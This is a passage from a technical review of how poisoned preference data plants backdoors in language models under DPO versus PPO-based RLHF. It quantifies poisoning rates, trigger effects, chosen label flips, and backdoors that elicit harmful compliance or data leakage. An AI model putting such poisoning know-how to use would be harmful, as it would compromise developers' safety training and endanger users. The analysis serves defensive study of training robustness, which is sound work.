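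The usual DPO loss has no ridge penalty, though stopping training early might have a similar effect. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, a comparison moves $v$ only $\beta^2$ times as far as it moves $\omega$ from the same gap. One factor of $\beta$ comes from the gradient and the other from the definition of $v$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's implicit reward would need about 100 times as many steps to fit the same labels. A difference this large is unlikely in practice, because developers usually choose a separate learning rate for each method and common optimizers rescale gradients.

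The theorem also provides no information when the clean dataset is large, because the lower bound for DPO then falls to zero or below. A rough calculation suggests that this restriction is serious. Nika and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that it is not serious, because an attacker's target is usually far from the reference model. With the 42,537 harmless-base comparisons as the clean data, $\lambda$ of 1 and β of 0.1, however, the bound is above zero only if $D$ exceeds about 109, and it is large enough to show that DPO is harder to poison only if $D$ exceeds about 8,600.

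At that distance, the reward vector would have a length of about 860, even though each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1. Two answers could then differ in reward by hundreds of points, although a difference of 10 already makes a preference almost certain. A larger $\lambda$ would lower the required distance but would also make the model less responsive to unpoisoned labels. For datasets of this size, the theorem gives little reason to prefer DPO.

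Nika and colleagues also leave label flips to future work. Their result covers attackers who add comparisons, so it does not directly apply to the attacks of Rando and Tramèr or those of Pathmanathan and colleagues.

### Bounds for corrupted labels in general

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, studied false labels in both methods without assuming a particular target. Their adversary can inspect the whole dataset and then replace at most a share $\alpha$ of the labels with any values. Under the same linear assumptions, they reduced both methods to logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The vector to estimate is the true reward vector in RLHF and $\beta(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{SFT}})$ in DPO, where $\theta^*$ and $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ are the parameters of the best policy and of the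 SFT model. The DPO vector uses the same change of variables as $v$.

For each method, they proved an upper bound on how much true reward the final policy can lose. Both bounds contain a term proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of false labels, and this term remains however many comparisons the developer collects. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5% to 5% increases the term by a factor of about 3.2. For RLHF, they proved a stronger bound, proportional to $\alpha$, when the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space.

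The analysis also covers developers who randomly flip some labels to protect annotators' privacy. If the attacker corrupts labels after this step, the corruption term grows by the same factor in RLHF and DPO. With 27% of labels flipped for privacy, the factor is about 2.2.

The RLHF and DPO bounds differ mainly in how they depend on data coverage. The RLHF bound depends on how well the data cover a single benchmark policy. The DPO bound depends on coverage of every policy the model could represent, which is often much worse. False labels might therefore do more damage through DPO than through RLHF with pessimism, a technique that assumes low rewards where the data leave the reward uncertain. The RLHF bound relies on pessimism, but the usual PPO objective does not include it, so the bound does not show that ordinary PPO has this advantage.

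Yang and colleagues' work on defending against label flips gives bounds only for DPO, so it doesn't help compare the two methods. Zhou and colleagues give upper bounds for both, but these can't show which method is damaged more, because the actual damage may be far below either bound.

Their bounds are also a poor guide to backdoors. They apply to the average loss of reward across prompts, which a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase would barely change. Restricting the bounds to prompts with the trigger would not help, because the theory requires fewer than half of the labels to be false, and all the labels on those prompts can be false.

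## Whether the model produces the poisoned behavior during training

DPO can teach a policy an answer it would almost never have given on its own, because the answer is already in the dataset, whereas PPO can reward an answer only after the policy has sampled it.

Reward-model RLHF may therefore filter out the poison or amplify it, depending on how often the policy already shows the planted behavior. Sanderson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they poisoned the SFT data in some runs and left it clean in others.

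### How many harmful answers PPO can reward

Suppose PPO makes one pass over the harmless-base prompts, samples one answer to each, and starts from a policy that complies with a triggered harmful request 0.1% of the time. If the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the data, the pass includes about 212 triggered prompts and produces 0.2 harmful answers on average, with a 19% chance of at least one. With 5% poisoned, about 2,130 triggered prompts produce about 2 harmful answers. If earlier SFT poisoning has made compliance 90% likely, 212 triggered prompts produce about 190 harmful answers.

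DPO gets 212 harmful answers from 212 poisoned comparisons in every epoch, however unlikely the policy is to write them.

These counts treat the policy as fixed, but training changes it. A toy policy with only two options, the planted behavior and an honest answer, shows how the starting point matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the planted behavior and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, which training adjusts. If the planted behavior earns $\Delta$ more reward, and we ignore the KL penalty, the average push that reinforcement learning gives to $z$ is

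$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

A DPO comparison that prefers the planted behavior gives a push of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds in the reference model. The first push almost vanishes when $p$ is small. The second does not depend on $p$ itself, only on how far training has already moved the policy. The table shows how many equal-sized gradient steps each method needs to bring the behavior to 50%, relative to a start at 10%, with a β of 0.1 for DPO.

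| Starting probability | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 76 | 3.6 |

Each column has its own unit, so their values cannot be compared directly, but they show that a rare starting behavior delays reinforcement learning far more than it delays DPO. Real training follows this pattern less closely, because common optimizers rescale gradients and what a language model learns on one prompt carries over to others. This carry-over probably hurts the attacker at first, because PPO rewards refusals on all the prompts without the trigger.

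*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* gives an example of the delay. The planted behavior was to send questions to an outside service that the attacker had set up to return correct answers. On Qwen3-8B, the rate of calls to the service stayed at about 0% for the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. The reward was never poisoned, and the behavior spread because calling the service earned more reward.

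Reinforcement learning can also plant a backdoor without help from SFT if the model already misbehaves often enough. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, did this by poisoning about 2% of the training prompts. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 9–25% of triggered test prompts.

### Poisoning SFT, the comparisons, or both

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B with SFT, then with one epoch of either DPO or PPO. The SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. To poison this data, they added a trigger to randomly chosen harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. To poison the comparisons, they added the same trigger to randomly chosen harmless-base prompts and swapped the labels.

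The SFT poisoning rates are shares of the 4,500 refusal examples, so 2% means 90 examples. Those were enough for the models to comply with more than 90% of triggered requests before any preference training. In the preference data, a 2% rate means about 850 poisoned comparisons.

| Poisoned data | Attack success after DPO | Attack success after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Comparisons only | 92.8% at 1.5%, 100% at 2% | Near 0% at 5% |
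| Both | 100% with 0.5% of SFT refusals and 1% of comparisons | High with 2% of SFT refusals and 5% of comparisons, except on Qwen 1.7B |

The results fit the sampling explanation well. Poisoned comparisons alone work in DPO, which trains the policy directly on the harmful answers they contain. They fail in PPO unless SFT has already taught the policy to give such answers when the prompt contains the trigger.

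Sanderson and colleagues call the two kinds of poison additive under DPO and complementary under PPO. "Additive" is a loose description, since poisoning up to 4% of the SFT refusals had no effect when the DPO data were clean. SFT poisoning only reduced the number of poisoned comparisons that DPO needed. This makes sense even though DPO doesn't sample, because the SFT model is DPO's reference model, and a policy that starts out likely to comply needs to change less.

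They also compare attack budgets by adding the two percentages, although these are shares of different datasets. They describe 2% of SFT refusals plus 0.5% of comparisons as a larger budget than 0.5% plus 1%, and note that it did worse, with 60.8% success against 100%. If they used all the harmless-base comparisons, the budget they call larger was about 300 examples and the other about 450. Correcting this slightly strengthens the finding that splitting the poison between the two stages helps, because poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone takes about 640 examples and was slightly less successful than the split attack with 450. On Qwen 1.7B, the split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in training.

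The chart of success rates for different mixtures of SFT and comparison poisoning is labeled Qwen 1.7B and shows the combined attack working under PPO, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant, so the label is probably wrong. Separate results for Llama show the same pattern. A clean reward model scored triggered answers lower than untriggered ones only when both the SFT data and the comparisons were poisoned. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, replacing 0.5% of the SFT refusals, or about 23 examples, was enough to produce a clear difference in scores.

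### Two attackers with different triggers

If PPO needs the policy to produce harmful answers on the triggered prompts, it should matter whether SFT and the comparisons use the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues tested this on Llama by giving each stage its own trigger, as if two attackers were working independently. They poisoned 1% of the SFT refusals, then either 1% of the comparisons for DPO or 3% for PPO.

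After DPO, the model's answers to prompts without a trigger scored 1.14 on average under a clean reward model. Adding the trigger planted in the preference comparisons lowered the average to −5.23, while adding the trigger planted during SFT lowered it only to 0.44. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the comparison trigger had almost none.

The sampling explanation predicts the PPO result. SFT had taught the policy to comply when the prompt contained one trigger, but the poisoned reward model favored compliance when the prompt contained a different one. The policy therefore rarely gave harmful answers to the prompts where the reward model would have rewarded them. The test would have been stronger at 5%, the rate in most of the successful combined attacks, because an attack at 3% might have failed even with a shared trigger.

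### The model that resisted PPO

The result for Qwen 1.7B is harder to explain. After PPO, its answers with and without the trigger received nearly the same scores, even when 2% of the SFT refusals and 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. If SFT had made compliance common in this model too, PPO training would have produced many harmful answers that could be rewarded.

Sanderson and colleagues attribute the resistance to the model's small capacity. But the model clearly had enough capacity to hold the backdoor, because DPO raised its attack success to 100% with clean SFT data and 2% of the comparisons poisoned. More specifically, the reward model may have failed to learn the reversal. If it was as small as the policy, it may have continued to score refusals higher when the trigger was present. PPO would then have removed the backdoor for the same reason it does under a clean reward model.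 They do not report the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs, which would settle this.

Even if the policy often samples the poisoned behavior, RLHF reinforces it only if the reward model scores the policy's own version of it higher than the policy's other responses.

### Adding a DPO stage before PPO

Some developers use both methods in sequence, so Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO against a reward model trained on data in which 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

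When the SFT data and the reward model were poisoned but the DPO data was clean, the backdoor largely disappeared during DPO, and PPO did not bring it back. When the DPO data was poisoned instead of the SFT data, the backdoor lasted through PPO, with a clear gap between triggered and untriggered scores late in training. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong backdoor.

The first of these results counts against their claim that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor and that poisoned preference training can revive it. The two-stage experiments cannot show revival because they compare separate runs, and no clean stage had suppressed the backdoor in the runs with poisoned comparisons. The three-stage run tests revival directly, and the poisoned reward model failed to bring the behavior back. Clean DPO had probably made harmful answers too rare for PPO to find.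 The model's weights may still contain traces of the backdoor that this attack could not exploit.

The poisoned reward model's contribution is less clear when the DPO data were poisoned. All the three-stage runs used a poisoned reward model, so they don't show whether clean PPO, which removed a backdoor planted by SFT, would also have removed one planted by DPO.

### Could the training settings explain the gap?

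The DPO and PPO runs differed in other ways besides whether the policy sampled its own answers. Sanderson and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. They updated all the weights in DPO but used LoRA in PPO, with a learning rate 16 times as high to compensate.

The difference in β is the most serious problem, because it could produce much of the pattern by itself. Suppose poisoned labels put the harmful answer 1 point above a refusal. At the optimum, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 22,000, and a β of 0.3 by only 28:

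| Probability in the reference model | Optimum with β = 0.1 | Optimum with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (clean SFT) | 96% | 3% |
| 90% (poisoned SFT) | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

With these numbers, poisoned comparisons alone would succeed in DPO but would need SFT poisoning in PPO, even if PPO could sample every possible answer. But with a reward gap of 2 points, the 3% would be 44%, and the penalty would no longer explain a near-zero success rate. Sanderson and colleagues do not report the gaps their reward models learned, so the penalty remains a plausible rival explanation.

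The comparison between DPO and PPO is therefore weaker than the comparison within PPO. The runs with and without SFT poisoning used the same β, LoRA setup and learning rate, and only the combined attack worked. This is good evidence that the starting policy matters, but it doesn't show whether that is because PPO samples from that policy or because the penalty keeps PPO close to it.

Rando and Tramèr's experiments help separate the effect of sampling from that of the KL penalty. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, their backdoor appeared after a second epoch of PPO but not after the first. An extra epoch does not change the optimum, so after the first epoch PPO had not yet reached what the penalty allowed. The second epoch gave it either the additional samples it needed or more time to learn from them. A better test would start from a clean SFT model and vary the number of samples per prompt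 and β separately. If sampling is the limit, drawing 32 answers to each prompt should help the attack even at a β of 0.3.

### Does the attack need poisoned SFT data?

Sanderson and colleagues got a near-zero result when only the comparisons were poisoned. This seems to contradict a footnote in which Rando and Tramèr say that their attack also works with benign SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues' later finding deserves more weight because only they published results for that case.

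Both could still be right, because the two groups started from different policies. Sanderson and colleagues' clean SFT data included 4,500 explicit refusals of harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An annotator had judged each answer only more helpful, or less harmful, than one alternative. A model that imitates such answers probably complies with harmful requests more often than one trained on thousands of refusals. Rando and Tramèr also found that clean PPO substantially raised their SFT models' harmlessness scores, so those models had considerable room to improve.

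A small difference in the starting rate would be enough. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, PPO gets about 21 harmful answers in one pass if the policy complies with 1% of triggered requests, and about 2 if it complies with 0.1%. Sanderson and colleagues' test of 250 prompts could not reliably distinguish these policies, because even at a true rate of 1%, about one such test in twelve would yield no harmful answers.

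If this explanation is correct, an attacker who controls only comparisons is more likely to succeed against a developer who does little safety training during SFT. Neither group measured how often its clean SFT models complied when sampled many times, so the explanation remains a guess.

### Backdoors that reinforcement learning leaves alone

Training with a clean reward does not always remove a backdoor that the model already has. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to handle customer-service tasks with software tools. They poisoned 5% of its SFT examples so that a trigger made it leak user information. Then they applied GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards the ones that score above the group's average. The 200 GRPO tasks contained no trigger, and the reward depended only on whether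 the agent completed the task.

| | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After 1 epoch of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After 2 epochs | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After 3 epochs | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward based only on outcomes does not discourage the leak, since the agent can leak data and still complete the task. The trigger was also absent during training, so nothing prompted the agent to leak data, and even a penalty for leaks would almost never have applied.

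In Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO runs, the training prompts contained no trigger either, yet the backdoor disappeared. This is probably because their reward model penalized harmful compliance in general, and the effect generalized to triggered prompts. Learning to complete customer-service tasks does not similarly train a model to avoid leaking data.

Other experiments with clean training after a backdoor mostly fit this distinction. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding agents that sent secret credentials to an attacker in 100% of triggered tests. Clean SFT reduced this rate to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After 150 steps of GRPO with a reward for solving software tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test with the trigger earlier in the task,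 the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. Each rate comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so the increase may be due to chance.

Clean DPO also varies in how much of a backdoor it removes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data to plant a backdoor that made the model run an attacker's command. On their 4B model, attack success was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after DPO on safety comparisons from HH-RLHF, and 92.7% after GRPO. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the command, so 92% would correspond to only about 8% of individual answers if every prompt were equally vulnerable. Still, DPO left the rate essentially unchanged, whereas DPO on the same family of comparisons eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor. These comparisons concern polite and harmful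 conversation, so they bear directly on a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests but hardly at all on one that runs a command.

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) used even less related comparisons. Two epochs of DPO on 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions reduced a behavior planted during SFT from 60% to 51%, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.8% to 51.2%. The small drop in the planted behavior may therefore reflect general damage to the model as much as any removal of the backdoor.

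*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is a less clear case. According to Zhan and colleagues, it found that backdoors for inserting vulnerable code survived PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Safety training can evidently fail to remove a backdoor when the model doesn't produce the backdoored behavior during that training, even if the reward would penalize it.

### When the same reward model filters or amplifies

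A poisoned reward model can filter out a behavior that the policy rarely samples and amplify the same behavior once the policy samples it often. This explains most of the conflicting evidence. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks always succeeded when the planted opinion was already above 5.3% after SFT, and Wang and colleagues lengthened answers easily because every model already produces answers of varying length. In contrast, a model that nearly always refuses rarely produces the harmful answers that a universal backdoor is meant to elicit.

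The word "filter" is somewhat misleading here because the false preference remains in the reward model's scores, and a second epoch or a policy with a different SFT stage can expose it. An unpoisoned reward model filters in a stronger sense, since it lowers the probability of a bad behavior each time the policy samples it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* accordingly limits its warning to behaviors that earn more reward than the alternatives. It argues that reinforcement learning would suppress a behavior that lowers the reward and would not affect one unrelated to the reward.

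Whether the policy produces the poisoned behavior often enough for training to reinforce it depends partly on the amount of sampling. If the behavior appears in 0.1% of answers to triggered prompts, one pass over 2,130 such prompts yields about 2 examples with one sample per prompt, 34 with 16 samples, and 68 with 32. Developers who draw more answers per prompt to make reinforcement learning work better therefore also give a rare planted behavior more chances to earn a reward. Such a behavior would be hard to detect beforehand. Even a developer who knew the trigger and tested 250 prompts would miss it 78% of the time.

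## Whether a learned preference spreads to new prompts and shows in the text

For a poisoning attack to succeed, the false preference has to carry over to prompts outside the poisoned set, and the model has to write the kind of answer it has learned to prefer. Either step can fail even if the model ranks the answers in the poisoned comparisons as the attacker intended, and a low attack success rate does not distinguish between these two failures.

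### Spread after supervised fine-tuning

To test whether PPO spreads their backdoor to new prompts, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% poisoning, the rates at which the PPO attack had worked. These models showed no universal backdoor on unseen prompts and topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is responsible for the spread, and hypothesize that PPO generalizes better than SFT.

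Like Sanderson and colleagues' attack, which used only 90 poisoned examples, other attacks show that SFT can also spread a backdoor to new prompts. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, SFT on data that was 2% to 10% poisoned produced the planted behavior on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs, across 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario. These behaviors were narrower than a universal backdoor, and one was refusing harmless questions about two sensitive topics.

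The contrast between planted and ordinary answers may explain the different results. Sanderson and colleagues planted harmful answers among thousands of refusals, so the trigger marked an obvious change. In Anthropic's data, a planted answer may be only slightly more harmful than the answer it replaced. SFT also discards the rejected answer, while a reward model is trained on both answers and can learn what separates them. PPO then applies what the reward model learned to thousands of newly written answers. If this is right, the comparisons contributed as much as PPO to the spread in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

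The number of different poisoned prompts also seems to matter, and may matter more than the total number of poisoned examples. In one sentiment-classification experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 100 poisoned examples from an independent training set gave an attack success rate of at least 99%, while 200 examples made by repeating or paraphrasing about 50 texts gave less than 8%. The paper suggests that the smaller pool covered too narrow a range of content.

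### How explicit and implicit rewards generalize

In the reward-model pipeline, a false preference can spread when the reward model scores answers it has never seen. Researchers call this separate network an explicit reward model, to distinguish it from DPO's implicit reward. Several studies have compared how well the two generalize, but none poisoned their data, so any conclusions about poisoning have to be inferred from their results.

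Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on the same comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often each scored the preferred answer higher. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the two were evenly matched, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On comparisons from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, usually by a small margin. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. In separate tests with Gemma-2B, the explicit model also did better when only the prompts or only the source of the answers changed.

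Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the difference to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers $h$ that largely reflects meaning. If these representations stay fixed, one training step on the comparison $(x, y_w, y_l)$ changes the score of another answer $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$ by

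$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model fits the comparison. The new answer gains reward if its representation is closer to that of the preferred answer than to that of the rejected one, whatever words it uses. The implicit reward adds up log-probability ratios over an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), so its change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of another that means the same thing in different words.

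One experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers were four handwritten expressions of agreement, and the rejected ones were four of disagreement. On new prompts with the same eight answers, explicit reward models and the implicit rewards from direct preference optimization both ranked every pair correctly. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would get about 50%, so training had taught the implicit rewards to favor disagreement in the reworded answers.

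A larger test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave a more mixed result:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same dataset, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
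| Math | A different set of math answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better on new wording, but the implicit rewards did better when the models were trained on chat and tested on math and code. Lin and colleagues had found that the explicit model did better on nearly all their new datasets, which mostly contained chat, question answering and summaries. So neither kind of reward generalizes better to every new subject.

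Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, came closest to testing false labels. They assigned the labels in HH-RLHF at random, then trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same Pythia-1.4B model for three epochs. DPO memorized the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's training loss stayed near that of random guessing. They attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the language model. All the runs used the same learning rate, so the explicit model might have memorized the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate.

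This result suggests that an explicit reward model is better at ignoring scattered false labels. It is weak evidence about backdoors, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. A backdoor links a trigger to reversed labels, and Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned that link easily. Memorizing a random label also teaches a model nothing that an attacker could spread to other prompts.

If the results on clean data carry over to poisoned data, a reward model that generalizes well should spread false preferences as readily as honest ones. It should extend a preference for harmful compliance to compliant answers in any wording, while DPO should extend it mainly to answers that resemble the planted ones. Poisoning DPO would then work better for planting a fixed slogan than a general disposition. Yet Sanderson and colleagues' DPO attack worked on all their test prompts with 2% of the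 comparisons poisoned, so any such weakness did not prevent a universal backdoor. Compliant answers may share enough wording, especially in their first few words, for the preference to spread.

### Preferring an answer without writing it

The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows how far a model's preferences can differ from the text it writes. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the attacker wanted the model to volunteer a negative opinion of it. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer expressed such an opinion, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it. The researchers trained public Pythia and Qwen models, which had already undergone SFT, for one epoch on HH-RLHF comparisons, 10% of them poisoned.

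| | Pythia-2.8B, before → after DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the planted answer is more probable | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| Answers to new AI-related prompts that express the negative opinion | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
| Helpfulness score | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |

Qwen learned the planted ranking slightly better than Pythia, but the opinion appeared much less often in Qwen's text. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, since Qwen's helpfulness score rose by 18 points in the same run.

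The first two rows come from different prompts, however, so the gap between 99.6% and 7% could reflect the preference failing to spread to new prompts, the model failing to write the preferred answer, or both. Ranking held-out pairs and sampling answers to the training prompts would separate the two, but the paper reports neither. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

At least part of the gap could come from the DPO loss, which depends only on how training changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a planted answer 0.1% of the time, the honest answer in the same comparison 1% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. With a β of 0.1, DPO's loss is the same for three very different policies:

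| | Planted answer | Honest answer in the pair | Planted ÷ honest | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.41 |
| Policy B | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 0.41 |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.41 |

All three policies have the same wide preference margin for the planted answer, but only policy A generates it often. Policy B generates it no more often than the reference model does, and policy C generates it less often. PPO's objective, by contrast, is computed only from answers the policy generates.

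Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this point in 2025. An implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The result also holds if "correct" means whatever the attacker wants. With a margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a behavior that starts at one in a million could win every comparison and still appear in only 2.2% of answers. For a behavior that starts at 0.1%, the limit is above 100% and therefore no constraint, so the theorem matters most for behaviors that the reference model almost never produces.

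Their experiment also avoids the mismatch between training and test prompts. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, over routes that don't. The preference spread to new graphs, where the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly, but the model produced no cycles when asked to write one, even for graphs it had trained on. The gap between ranking and writing should usually be smaller for a planted opinion, because writing a negative remark about AI is easier than finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a hard computational problem.

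A model trained with DPO can therefore learn a false preference without generating text that reflects it, much as PPO can fail to transfer a poisoned reward model's preference to the policy.

### When both answers become less likely

Policy C can occur in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer but lowers that of the rejected answer even more. Several earlier papers had noticed the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also occurs on test data, not only on the comparisons used in training.

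DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. DPO pushes the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction may favor a third answer with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

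This can undo safety training even when every label is correct. In the same 2024 paper, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, by a measure based on the model's representations, prevented the drop. An attacker might therefore be able to weaken a model's refusals by adding correctly labeled pairs of similar refusals, although the paper did not test such an attack.

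Displacement could also explain why the models in the AI-opinion experiment learned the ranking but seldom expressed the opinion. The two answers in each poisoned pair had nearly the same content, and displacement tends to be strongest in such pairs. Measuring whether the planted answers' own probabilities rose or fell would test this, but the paper reports only the answers' ranking. The paper's more general explanation is that DPO optimizes a relative preference, while SFT directly raises the probability of the planted answer.

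An attack on Llama-2-7b-chat provides some evidence that similar answers weaken poisoned DPO. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found DPO ineffective at planting a positive bias toward a topic. The researchers conjecture that the model's ordinary answers were already fairly positive, so DPO had little difference between them and the biased answers to enlarge. The attack worked better when the researchers added the biased text to the end of the answer, which gave DPO a distinct suffix to learn.

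The DPO attack by Sanderson and colleagues may have worked much better than the AI-opinion attack, even at a lower poisoning rate, because its poisoned pairs contrasted a harmful answer with a refusal. Those usually differ much more than an answer with a negative aside differs from the same answer without it. The models, datasets and training methods also differed, so a proper test would keep these fixed and vary only how similar the two answers in each poisoned pair are.

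## How far the DPO loss itself is to blame

If DPO passes on more poison because of its particular loss, developers could fix the problem by changing that loss, but this would help much less if the cause is training directly on the two answers in each comparison. Most of the evidence points to direct training. A reward model's loss weights false labels in the same way as DPO's, and other direct methods are nearly as easy to poison. However, there is one theoretical argument that DPO is especially vulnerable when every label on a comparison agrees, which is the situation a trigger creates.

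### How hard a false label pulls

Each training step moves the policy against the gradient of the DPO loss, which is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second factor makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the comparison affects the update. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so every comparison has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls toward 0 as the policy learns to rank the pair as labeled, and rises toward 1 if the policy ranks the pair the other way.

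A flipped label on a clear-cut pair therefore gets a large weight. Suppose similar honest comparisons have trained the policy to favor the better answer by an implicit-reward gap of 3. An honest label on such a pair has a weight of 0.05 and a flipped one 0.95, so one flipped label has about as much effect as 20 honest ones. A small share of flipped labels can thus stop a large honest majority from widening the gap. With 5% of the labels flipped, training settles at a gap of 2.9, where each flipped label has 19 times the weight of an honest one.

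None of this is peculiar to DPO. The reward model's loss has the same weight, with its scores in place of the implicit rewards.

### Why chosen flips beat random ones

Pathmanathan and colleagues selected the pairs that a cleanly trained model ranked in the labeled order by the widest margins. Flipping the labels on those pairs contradicts the honest data most strongly, and they describe the attack as maximizing the error of clean training.

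The weight cannot explain the whole advantage of selected flips. It never exceeds 1, and random flips probably have an average weight of at least 0.5, so selection can at most double it. Selection may help as much by avoiding pairs whose original label was wrong. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with only about 74% of the honest labels on held-out pairs. If the model was right about the rest, roughly a quarter of random flips would correct a bad label, canceling up to half of the attack. Together the two effects could make selected flips about four times as effective as random ones, which is close to the saving in the poison scores, although the calculation is very rough.

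Selecting pairs to poison by gradient direction as well as margin worked less well than selecting them by margin alone. On Mistral, with 1% of the comparisons poisoned and five epochs of training, pairs chosen by margin gave a poison score of 4.57. Choosing a larger set by margin, then keeping the pairs whose gradients best matched the average direction, gave a score of 2.82.

Rando and Tramèr's "most harmful" selection was a similar rule, but it hardly affected their reward model's accuracy. It might still have widened the gaps between the reward model's scores, which accuracy does not measure.

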